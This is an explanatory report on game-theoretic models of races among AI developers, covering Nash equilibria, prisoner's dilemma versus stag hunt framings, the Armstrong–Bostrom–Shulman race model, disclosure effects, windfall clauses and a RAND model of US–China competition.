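# Game-theoretic models of competition among AI developers: Nash equilibrium and ecosystem models

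## What a game model of AI developers contains

Game-theoretic models of AI competition describe mathematically how companies building advanced artificial intelligence decide how fast to go when each company's result depends on what the others decide. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams racing to build the first AI. Economists and computer scientists have since produced many more such models.

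In all of these models, several developers (companies or teams) work on similar systems, and there is a prize for being first, or at least ahead. Safety work, such as testing a system before release, takes money and time, so a developer that does more of it moves more slowly. Doing less of it raises the chance that something goes badly wrong. A developer with no rivals could weigh the prize against the danger at its own pace, but one with rivals risks losing the prize if it delays for safety.

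*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of development. A developer that plays Safe pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. A developer that plays Unsafe pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round brings a modest benefit b, and finishing first brings a far larger prize B. An Unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe. In one example, c is 1, b is 4, B is 10,000 and s is 1.5, so a developer that always plays Unsafe finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds.

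### Players, actions, payoffs and information

A formal game has two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). In models of AI competition, the players are usually the developers. An action is what a player does at a given moment. Many models allow only two actions, Safe and Unsafe, but others let players choose a degree of safety or speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each of n teams picks a safety level between 0 and 1. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms sets its speed anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and can change it at any time.

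A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player might face. For example, "play Safe in the first round, then copy the rival's previous action" is a single strategy, though it can produce either action.

A payoff is a number that records how much a player values an outcome. It need not be money, and it covers only what that player cares about. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose their future profits in a disaster and count no other harm; the two economists remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about social losses. A model can therefore be internally correct even when a catastrophe for millions of outsiders has very little effect on a developer's choice. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability, so the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.

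A player's information is what it knows when it chooses, such as how far along its rivals are, what they did last, and what they stand to gain. Armstrong and colleagues solved their race model under three different assumptions about what players know. Fudenberg and Koh add a version of their model in which a rival cannot see a firm's newest capabilities until the firm deploys them.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

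A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, taking everyone else's choices as fixed. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict its rivals' choices. Most players don't have one, so their best choice depends on what the others choose, which in turn depends on what the others expect them to do.

Nash equilibrium is the standard way to cut through that regress. It is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In symbols, it is a set of choices a* such that

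u_i(a_i\*, a_-i\*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_-i\*) for every player i and every alternative a_i.

Here u_i is player i's payoff, a_i\* is its equilibrium choice, and a_-i\* are the equilibrium choices of all the other players. The left side is what i gets by keeping its equilibrium choice, and the right side is what it would get by switching while the others keep theirs. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. He also noted that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

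An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players. The inequality only rules out gains from one player changing their choice alone, so everyone might still gain if all of them changed together.

Encyclopedia.com's entry *Game Theory* splits the definition of Nash equilibrium into two requirements. Each player's action must be optimal given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct. The second requirement is hard to meet when companies keep their training runs secret.

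### One number, two games

In this example, two developers each choose between Safe and Unsafe. Each cell of the table shows the payoff of the developer whose choices label the rows, followed by its rival's payoff.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer plays Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival plays Safe, the developer gets 3 for Safe and 5 for Unsafe. If the rival plays Unsafe, the developer gets 0 for Safe and 1 for Unsafe. Unsafe is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The same holds for the rival, so in the only Nash equilibrium both play Unsafe and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both played Safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, although all prefer joint cooperation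 to joint defection.

Suppose the 5 becomes a 2 for both developers and the other payoffs stay the same. Racing against a restrained rival is now less attractive than joining it in restraint, perhaps because a lone racer runs a serious risk of disaster. The best response to Safe is now Safe (3 against 2), while the best response to Unsafe is still Unsafe (1 against 0). Neither action is dominant, and joint restraint and joint racing are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that such games are also called "assurance" and "trust" games, and the names fit because each developer's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to play Safe. If it puts that probability at p, Safe has an average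 payoff of 3p and Unsafe has an average payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so Safe is better exactly when p is above one half. (Because the two payoffs are equal at one half, there is a third equilibrium in which each developer chooses between the actions with equal probability. For the same reason, neither action is risk-dominant, meaning better against a rival equally likely to do either.) In the prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe has an average payoff of 1 + 4p, which is higher than 3p at every value of p, so no amount of trust makes Safe the better choice.

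It is hard to tell from executives' statements whether their firms are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers 3 each to 1 each, and would also advocate a pause that bound everybody. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had stopped and it remained free to carry on, and the question to Hassabis did not clearly separate that from support for a general pause.

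A game in which Unsafe is the dominant action is a dilemma only if both players would do better by both playing Safe. Unsafe dominates within each round of the race that human participants played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the same race to more companies, gives the round payoffs as 1.0 each if both play Safe, 2.0 each if both play Unsafe, and 2.4 for a lone Unsafe player and 0.6 for its Safe rival. Both players therefore get twice as much when both play Unsafe as when both play Safe. Any reason for caution must come from the risk that builds up over the race, which the round payoffs do not include.

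### Who bears the disaster

Models differ in whom a disaster harms. A private risk is the risk of a setback that harms only the developer that took it, as when a faulty product ruins the company that made it. A common risk is the risk of a disaster that harms every developer, whoever caused it. Han and colleagues use private risk in their main model, and so do Fernández Domingos and Han. Fudenberg and Koh use common risk. In their model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

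An invented example illustrates the difference between common and private risk. Two developers each choose whether to race or show restraint. If no disaster strikes, they earn 3 each when they make the same choice, while a lone racer earns 5 and its restrained rival earns 1. A disaster reduces a developer's payoff to zero. Under common risk, there is a 70 per cent chance of a single disaster that hits both developers if either races, and a second racer does not raise that chance. Under private risk, each racer faces its own 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a developer's payoff does not rise when disaster hits its rival.

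| Choices | Payoff without disaster | Expected payoff, common risk | Expected payoff, private risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This developer alone Unsafe | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| This developer alone Safe | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both Unsafe | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With private risk, Safe is dominant because it earns 3 rather than 1.5 against a Safe rival, and 1 rather than 0.9 against an Unsafe one. With common risk, the game is a stag hunt, because a developer whose rival is racing faces the same danger whether or not it races too, and holding back only reduces its income. Joint racing remains an equilibrium under common risk even when the danger is 90 or 99 per cent, whereas under private risk it stops being one once the danger passes two thirds. At 20 per cent, both versions are prisoner's dilemmas.

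However, Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the developers in the race share the setback, probably because the prize is so large. A Safe developer that meets an Unsafe one in a short race has almost certainly lost the 10,000 already, so it has little more to lose from a shared disaster. If the lone Safe developer in the table earned 0 instead of 1, the two columns on the right would be identical. The distinction between individual and shared setbacks therefore matters when a developer that falls behind still has something to lose.

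### What ecosystem models add

The number of players does not distinguish Nash models from ecosystem models. Nash defined equilibrium for n players and illustrated it with a three-person poker game. Five developers are in equilibrium if none of them could gain by switching strategies while the other four keep theirs. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams in a single race and solve for the equilibrium. The main model of Han and colleagues, by contrast, has a population of 100 developers, but they race in pairs.

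This report uses "ecosystem model" for models with many developers that differ or adjust over time, and for models that include other kinds of actor, such as users and regulators. It isn't a standard technical term. These models extend the table of two identical developers in as many as four ways.

- **Unequal developers.** A leader and a laggard need not share a best response. The laggard may have reason to race where the leader has reason to wait, and a single symmetric table cannot express this.
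- **Other kinds of actor.** Regulators appear in *To regulate or not* only as a fixed probability that someone catches an Unsafe developer, which then earns nothing that round. A regulator that is itself a player has costs and aims of its own, and may stop inspecting when inspection no longer seems worth the money. Users can likewise withhold their trust, or give it without checking.
- **A structure of contacts.** In the simplest population models every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines how the outcome of the race changes when the population has a structure that governs who interacts with whom.
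- **Adjustment over time.** Developers begin with some way of behaving and change it in the light of results. In the evolutionary models that Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, surveys, strategies that earn more spread through a population, so that what works depends on what everybody else is currently doing.

Only adjustment departs from equilibrium reasoning. A model can include unequal firms, a regulator with a budget and a network of rivalries, and still be solved for its Nash equilibria. A model with adjustment describes how players reach an outcome, instead of assuming that they already hold correct beliefs and act on them.

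### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about payoffs. In the two-by-two table, the disputed point is whether a developer gains more from racing alone than from joint restraint. That depends on how much of the prize the winner takes, how likely a disaster is, and who would suffer from it.

The number of developers can matter even when the payoffs look the same. If a single racer can spoil the stag hunt for everybody, Safe yields 3 only when all the others play Safe too, and a developer should choose it only if the chance of that is above 50 per cent. A developer that expects each rival to play Safe with an independent probability of 80 per cent should play Safe against one rival but race against four, because the chance that all four play Safe is about 41 per cent. Restraint is less fragile in some other models, and researchers disagree about the effect of adding developers.

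The direction of information's effect differs between models. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger. The two results are compatible because firms in the first game can respond to what they see, while teams in the second set their level of safety only once.

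A game model also specifies how developers come to their choices. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this makes little difference, since developers that calculate and developers that copy whoever earns more both end up racing. It matters much more in the stag hunt, where joint restraint and joint racing both satisfy the Nash inequality. The inequality gives no reason to expect one over the other, a weakness that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for any game with several equilibria. Suppose instead that a large population of developers meet at random and copy the better earners. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Safe earns more whenever over half of them play it, so a population that starts at 60 per cent Safe drifts towards restraint and one that starts at 40 per cent drifts towards racing.

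## One-shot equilibrium models: why developers cut safety, and what they know about rivals

Developers can end up racing through copying or careful calculation, and models of careful calculation give the stronger reason to think unsafe racing is rational. The simplest of these models are one-shot games, in which every player chooses once without seeing the others' choices. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team is reckless or wrong about the odds, and every team loses everything in a disaster, whoever causes it. The teams still cut safety, and the top two cut it to nothing if they are exactly level and know it.

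### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, meaning its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random, and every value between 0 and a maximum µ is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Losing teams never run their AI, so their lack of precautions does no direct harm.

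A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company has enmity, even without ill feeling, if it expects a winning rival to take most of its market or fears what that rival would do with the technology.

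The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 10, differences in capability will usually decide the race, because a team can gain at most 1 point by giving up all safety. If µ is 0.5, any team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions. In all versions of the model, a higher µ lowers the risk and higher enmity raises it.

### When every team knows where it stands

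Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. Or it can overtake. To do that it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

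The leader wants the highest safety level at which it still wins, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which it would prefer to the 0.1 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.25, overtaking and losing are both worth 0.05 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to cut further.

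Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's choice of safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and adds the runner-up's choice, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when the leader is below full safety, or 0.05 in the example. Although the runner-up loses, its choice keeps the leader's safety low. If the leader alone raised its safety from 0.25 to 0.5, the runner-up would win with a safety level of 0.05. The chance of disaster would rise from 75 to 95 per cent, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.01. People in AI companies often argue that a careful developer who slows down only lets a careless one win, and they are right at this equilibrium.

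(The two scores are in fact equal at the equilibrium, and the solution gives ties to the leader. That also permits other equilibria, in which the leader's safety is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.25 and the runner-up cuts below 0.05. But a runner-up that cut so far would regret it if it won, so Δ/e is the sensible solution.)

In the formula, the size of the lead matters as much as the strength of the enmity. If enmity were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same lead would be enough for complete safety. If the lead shrinks to zero, safety also falls to zero at any level of enmity above zero. Two evenly matched teams then face certain disaster and an expected payoff of zero. Neither can do better by being careful alone, since it would lose to a rival that takes no precautions. This extreme result comes from one of the model's assumptions.

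### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version of the race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, s. With two teams, each wins half the time. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also loses the team ε in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when es/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, s = µ/(ne), with the same maximum.

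In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses safety x/(1 + e), again capped at 1. Strong teams choose more safety because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams choose less because they otherwise have little chance of winning.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8:

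| Maximum capability µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.8% | 18.7% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. Cutting safety helps it only when the race is close, and adds danger without benefit when it would have won comfortably. A team that knows more can cut safety only when doing so helps it win. Its rival does the same, so the cuts largely cancel out in their effect on who wins but still add danger.

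Whether public knowledge is worse for safety than private knowledge depends on the teams' capabilities. In a race with µ = 2 and enmity 0.8, two teams might have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses complete safety, because its capability is high, and still wins. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind and chooses a safety level of 0.125, which means an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster. If the capabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, public knowledge is safer. The leader chooses 0.5 when it knows only that its own capability is low, but complete safety when it can see that its rival is far behind.

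Private knowledge is therefore dangerous when both teams are weak, and public knowledge is dangerous when they are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the table's first row and more dangerous in the others. At an enmity of 0.8, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous once µ exceeds about 1.54.

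Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, but this doesn't always follow from their formulas. In the text, they allow an exception when µ and enmity are both low. With two teams, however, the exception holds at any enmity below 1, provided µ is small enough.

### When disclosure calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues presented their findings as lessons for policy only if they held up in more realistic models. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, though an earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was about advanced AI, and the payoffs are the ones Armstrong and colleagues use. The chance that player i wins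 is

P(i wins) = exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)),

where k is a player's capability minus its safety, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in k wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 99 per cent when m is 50. As m goes to infinity the highest score wins for certain, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

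This means that disaster is no longer certain between equally capable teams. When two players are equally capable and know it, a small safety cut of ε raises a player's chance of winning by mε/4. Each extra win is worth es, but the cut lowers the payoff by ε in the half of cases the player would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = 2/(em). With enmity e = 0.8, these players keep complete safety up to a decisiveness of m = 2.5, choose s = 0.5 when m = 5, and choose s = 0.25 when m = 10. Their safety approaches zero only as m grows without limit, so the extreme result depends on assuming that even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

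Disclosure then has two opposing effects. If rivals learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they may cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger in races of low or moderate decisiveness, but the second can be stronger when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their worked example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and less dangerous above it. The exception is at very low decisiveness, where nobody cuts corners under either condition.

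This is because lower decisiveness changes behaviour most where the race is closest. A leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts safety only because a small cut is likely to decide the race, so once luck matters more, both quickly become more careful. A player that can't see its rival responds less. If it is weak, it keeps taking risks to make up for a disadvantage it can only guess at.

In this example, the penalty for openness appears at a decisiveness of about 6 and almost disappears as decisiveness approaches infinity. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe infinite decisiveness, give a risk of about 49.5 per cent under both private and public knowledge. How much harm disclosure does at high decisiveness depends heavily on µ, and nobody has measured µ or decisiveness for AI.

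Emery-Xu and colleagues say that a race's decisiveness should be low when developers must search many ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. On that reading, a race that developers can win by training familiar kinds of model with more computing power is decisive, and public knowledge of a narrow lead would be dangerous. Openness is safer if success depends on an undiscovered algorithm.

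They illustrate the argument with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force, which could not check his claims, privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. In the case of the satellite Sputnik, however, public information encouraged a race. Its launch in October 1957 showed that the two rivals were close, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it, because there is only one for each combination of wide or narrow gap and public or private knowledge, and they mostly show faster building rather than less care.

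A wide gap doesn't make every race safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a laggard waits until it has caught up if it is weak or the rivalry is moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

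In a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the results to AI companies. They argue that leading labs defied the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues by investing significantly in safety research even though they regularly published their results on capabilities. They explain this by saying that the path to advanced AI is so uncertain that cutting corners is not worth the risk. This is weak evidence against the prediction, however, because safety in the model is the chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster, and a lab can spend a great deal on safety research and still release a system sooner than it would have without a rival. Armstrong and colleagues also don't predict low safety in every case. In their model, a leader takes every precaution when its lead is as large as its rival's enmity.

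### When losers can cause the disaster too

The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ, where γ is between 0.5 and 1. The original model has γ = 1. When several companies run systems of similar power, γ is presumably closer to 0.5.

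Spreading the danger in this way makes the race riskier under all three conditions of knowledge, although the finding for public knowledge comes from simulations. One cause is a public goods problem. When γ is 0.5, a player's precautions contribute only half as much to the safety of its own victory, and the rest of their benefit goes to the rival's victory, which the player values at 1 − e. When players know no capabilities and enmity is 0.9, equal weights reduce the safety level they choose to 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's counted (0.5 plus 0.5 × 0.1), unless they were already at complete safety. Another cause is that losers tend to be the weaker players, who already take fewer precautions.

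However, a weak player now has a new reason to be careful, because its choices matter even if it loses. When knowledge is private and enmity is below its maximum, the weakest players become more careful and the moderately strong become the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should pay less attention to laggards and more to capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

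### Sharing the prize

In these models, developers cut safety because winning is worth more to them than losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* develops one such measure in detail, a windfall clause under which developers promise in advance to give a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes.

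A developer's view of those causes matters, and the model measures it with a "donation enmity", d, on the same scale as ordinary enmity. If d is 0, the developer values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and if d is 1, giving the money away is as bad as losing it in a disaster. The clause has two effects. It multiplies the value of success by 1 − τd, for winner and loser alike, which leaves their choices unchanged. And it multiplies enmity by

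(1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

which is below 1 whenever developers pledge something and see some value in the donations. The leader's safety rises accordingly, because a runner-up with less to lose from defeat has less reason to overtake.

In the earlier race, the lead was 0.2, enmity 0.8 and safety 0.25. If donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize reduces effective enmity to 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. A pledge of five sixths is enough for complete safety. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.25 to 0.67, even though it has promised most of the prize to others, because it is now certain to receive the prize. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.53.

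The clause is more attractive in more dangerous races because there is more disaster to avoid. If developers know each other's capabilities when they decide, at least one version of the clause benefits everybody whenever the leader's safety is below 1 and donation enmity is no higher than 0.5. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe already, which gains nothing from the clause and gives up part of its prize. That leader may have the least reason to sign, even though its signature would matter most.

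The result also depends on enforcement. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no developer can gain by leaving the sacrifice to others. But the winner has to honor it only after becoming immensely rich, and perhaps powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The result depends on why developers fear losing as well. The model treats the prize as divisible, like profits or market share. If companies race because each distrusts the others with powerful AI, giving away the money leaves most of the enmity in place.

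### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

A more accessible version of the argument for racing leaves out degrees of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries seeking AGI, meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the AI.

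Accelerating alone improves a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). When that is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is smaller than c, the game is a stag hunt. An invented example with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone improves the expected prize by 2, shows how the game changes with c:

| This country's situation | Expected payoff, c = 1 | Expected payoff, c = 3 |
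|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Holds back while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that if the United States and China both judge the benefits of being first to be greater than the risks, they face a prisoner's dilemma and will accelerate. If both come to judge the risks greater, restraint becomes possible, but only if they can share information and verify that each side is keeping to the slower pace. Verification helps only after this change in judgment, because it can make restraint possible in the stag hunt (right-hand column) but not in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma (left-hand column), where accelerating is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

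The title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula produces one only if the expected cost of a catastrophe is less than half of A − B, the difference between the prizes for first and second place. This is because x can't be negative, so accelerating alone never raises the expected prize by more than that amount. In the example, the expected cost must be below 2. If a catastrophe would cost 6, the average of the two prizes, a probability above one third is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. The report doesn't estimate A, B, c or x, so it shows what a government would have to believe for racing to be rational, but not whether those beliefs are true.

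Joint acceleration is an equilibrium at every value of c because the model, like the earlier example of common risk, assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If a second accelerating country raised the cost by more than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the best response to a racing rival would be to hold back.

### What the case for racing assumes

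All of these models let each player choose only once, so no player can respond when a rival stops. The argument that caution merely helps a careless rival depends on this assumption more than it may seem to. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, if the leader could commit publicly to complete safety before the runner-up chose, the runner-up would cut its safety to just under 0.8, which is enough to overtake. The chance of disaster would then be about 20 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the one-shot equilibrium. A leader that also cared about people outside the race might make this commitment, but one that cared only about its own payoff would not, because it would get 0.16 instead of 0.25.

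Players also know the payoffs and agree about them. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, and Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same estimate of the risk. In RAND's game, disagreement about the risk can lead both countries to accelerate, just as shared optimism does. With the numbers in the table, this happens if one country puts c at 1, the other puts it at 3, and each knows the other's view. The optimist accelerates whatever its rival does. The pessimist would hold back if its rival did, but it knows the optimist won't, so it accelerates too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when a disaster would harm some players more than others. A state that would take full precautions against a careful rival takes fewer against a careless one.

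Abraham and colleagues assume that there is only one winner and that coming first is better than coming second. If several developers can share the market, the difference between winning and losing shrinks, which removes much of the reason to cut safety. They acknowledge that a country might even do better by coming second and learning from the first. In their model, that would make B larger than A, and the baseline pace would become the best choice whatever the rival did.

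The models assume that a disaster would harm all the players. In one respect this strengthens the case that developers will race, because teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues accept a high chance of disaster even though they can't shift the harm onto a competitor. Real companies might bear less of the harm and so have even less reason for care. However, the models leave out private risks that favour caution, such as lawsuits or a ruined reputation after an accident. Abraham and colleagues also mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and slow down the developer that had hurried.

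Finally, the players are fully rational, and each correctly expects the others to be. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that less sophisticated teams could reach the same result through small reactions. In the example, the leader starts at complete safety and the runner-up cuts to just under 0.8 to get ahead. The leader trims its safety slightly to recover the lead, the runner-up cuts again, and this continues until the leader reaches 0.25 and the runner-up prefers to lose. Neither team needs to think beyond its next step. But the runner-up still loses, with an expected payoff of 0.05, when it could have had 0.2 by letting the leader stay at complete safety. A runner-up that foresaw the whole sequence, and could count on the leader not to cut first, would have no reason to begin it.

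## The view that developers face a coordination problem

The race that Abraham and colleagues model for RAND is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected harm from a catastrophe is low and a stag hunt when it is high. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Other writers think the expected harm is high enough to make the race a stag hunt. They accept Nash equilibrium and the assumption that players are selfish, but argue that people who call the race unavoidable have assumed the wrong payoffs. If these writers are right, a developer races only because it expects its rivals to race, and would stop if it were confident enough that they had stopped.

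### The cost of doom

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives the simplest mathematical version of this view. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) is the same act as using it, so nobody can retaliate once a rival has succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post replies that a lone racer has reason to hold back even if nobody can retaliate, because its own AI might destroy it.

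The argument has four premises. If neither of two developers builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. The first to build it loses control of it with probability p, in which case both developers get D, a large negative number. Otherwise, the first developer keeps control and gets W, the value of winning, and its rival gets −W. If both race, each is equally likely to be first, and only the first AI matters, because it can stop any later one.

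| This developer | Rival | Expected payoff | W = 1, D = −9, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Stops | (1 − p)W + pD | −1.0 |
| Races | Races | pD | −1.8 |
| Stops | Races | −(1 − p)W + pD | −2.6 |

In the right-hand column, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A developer whose rival has stopped does better to stop as well (0 against −1.0), and one whose rival is racing does better to race (−1.8 against −2.6). This is a stag hunt. Joint restraint is an equilibrium whenever racing alone is worth less than 0, which means that

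p > W/(W + |D|).

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if doom is as bad as winning is good. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The cost of losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so the post's author concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider defeat worse. But fear of defeat gives a state a reason to race only if its rival is racing or might be.

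Certainty is rare, though, and the threshold doesn't show how much confidence a developer needs. In the example, stopping gains 1.0 if the rival stops and loses 0.8 if the rival races. It is therefore the better choice if the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop (0.8 divided by 1.8). In general, the confidence needed is

(1 − p)W / (p|D|).

At a p of 11 per cent, just past the threshold, this comes to 90 per cent. It falls to 63 per cent when p is 15 per cent and to 26 per cent when p is 30 per cent. Racing remains the better choice against a rival equally likely to do either until p reaches about 18 per cent, so between 10 and 18 per cent restraint is an equilibrium but a fragile one. (With several rivals, a developer may need to trust all of them at once.)

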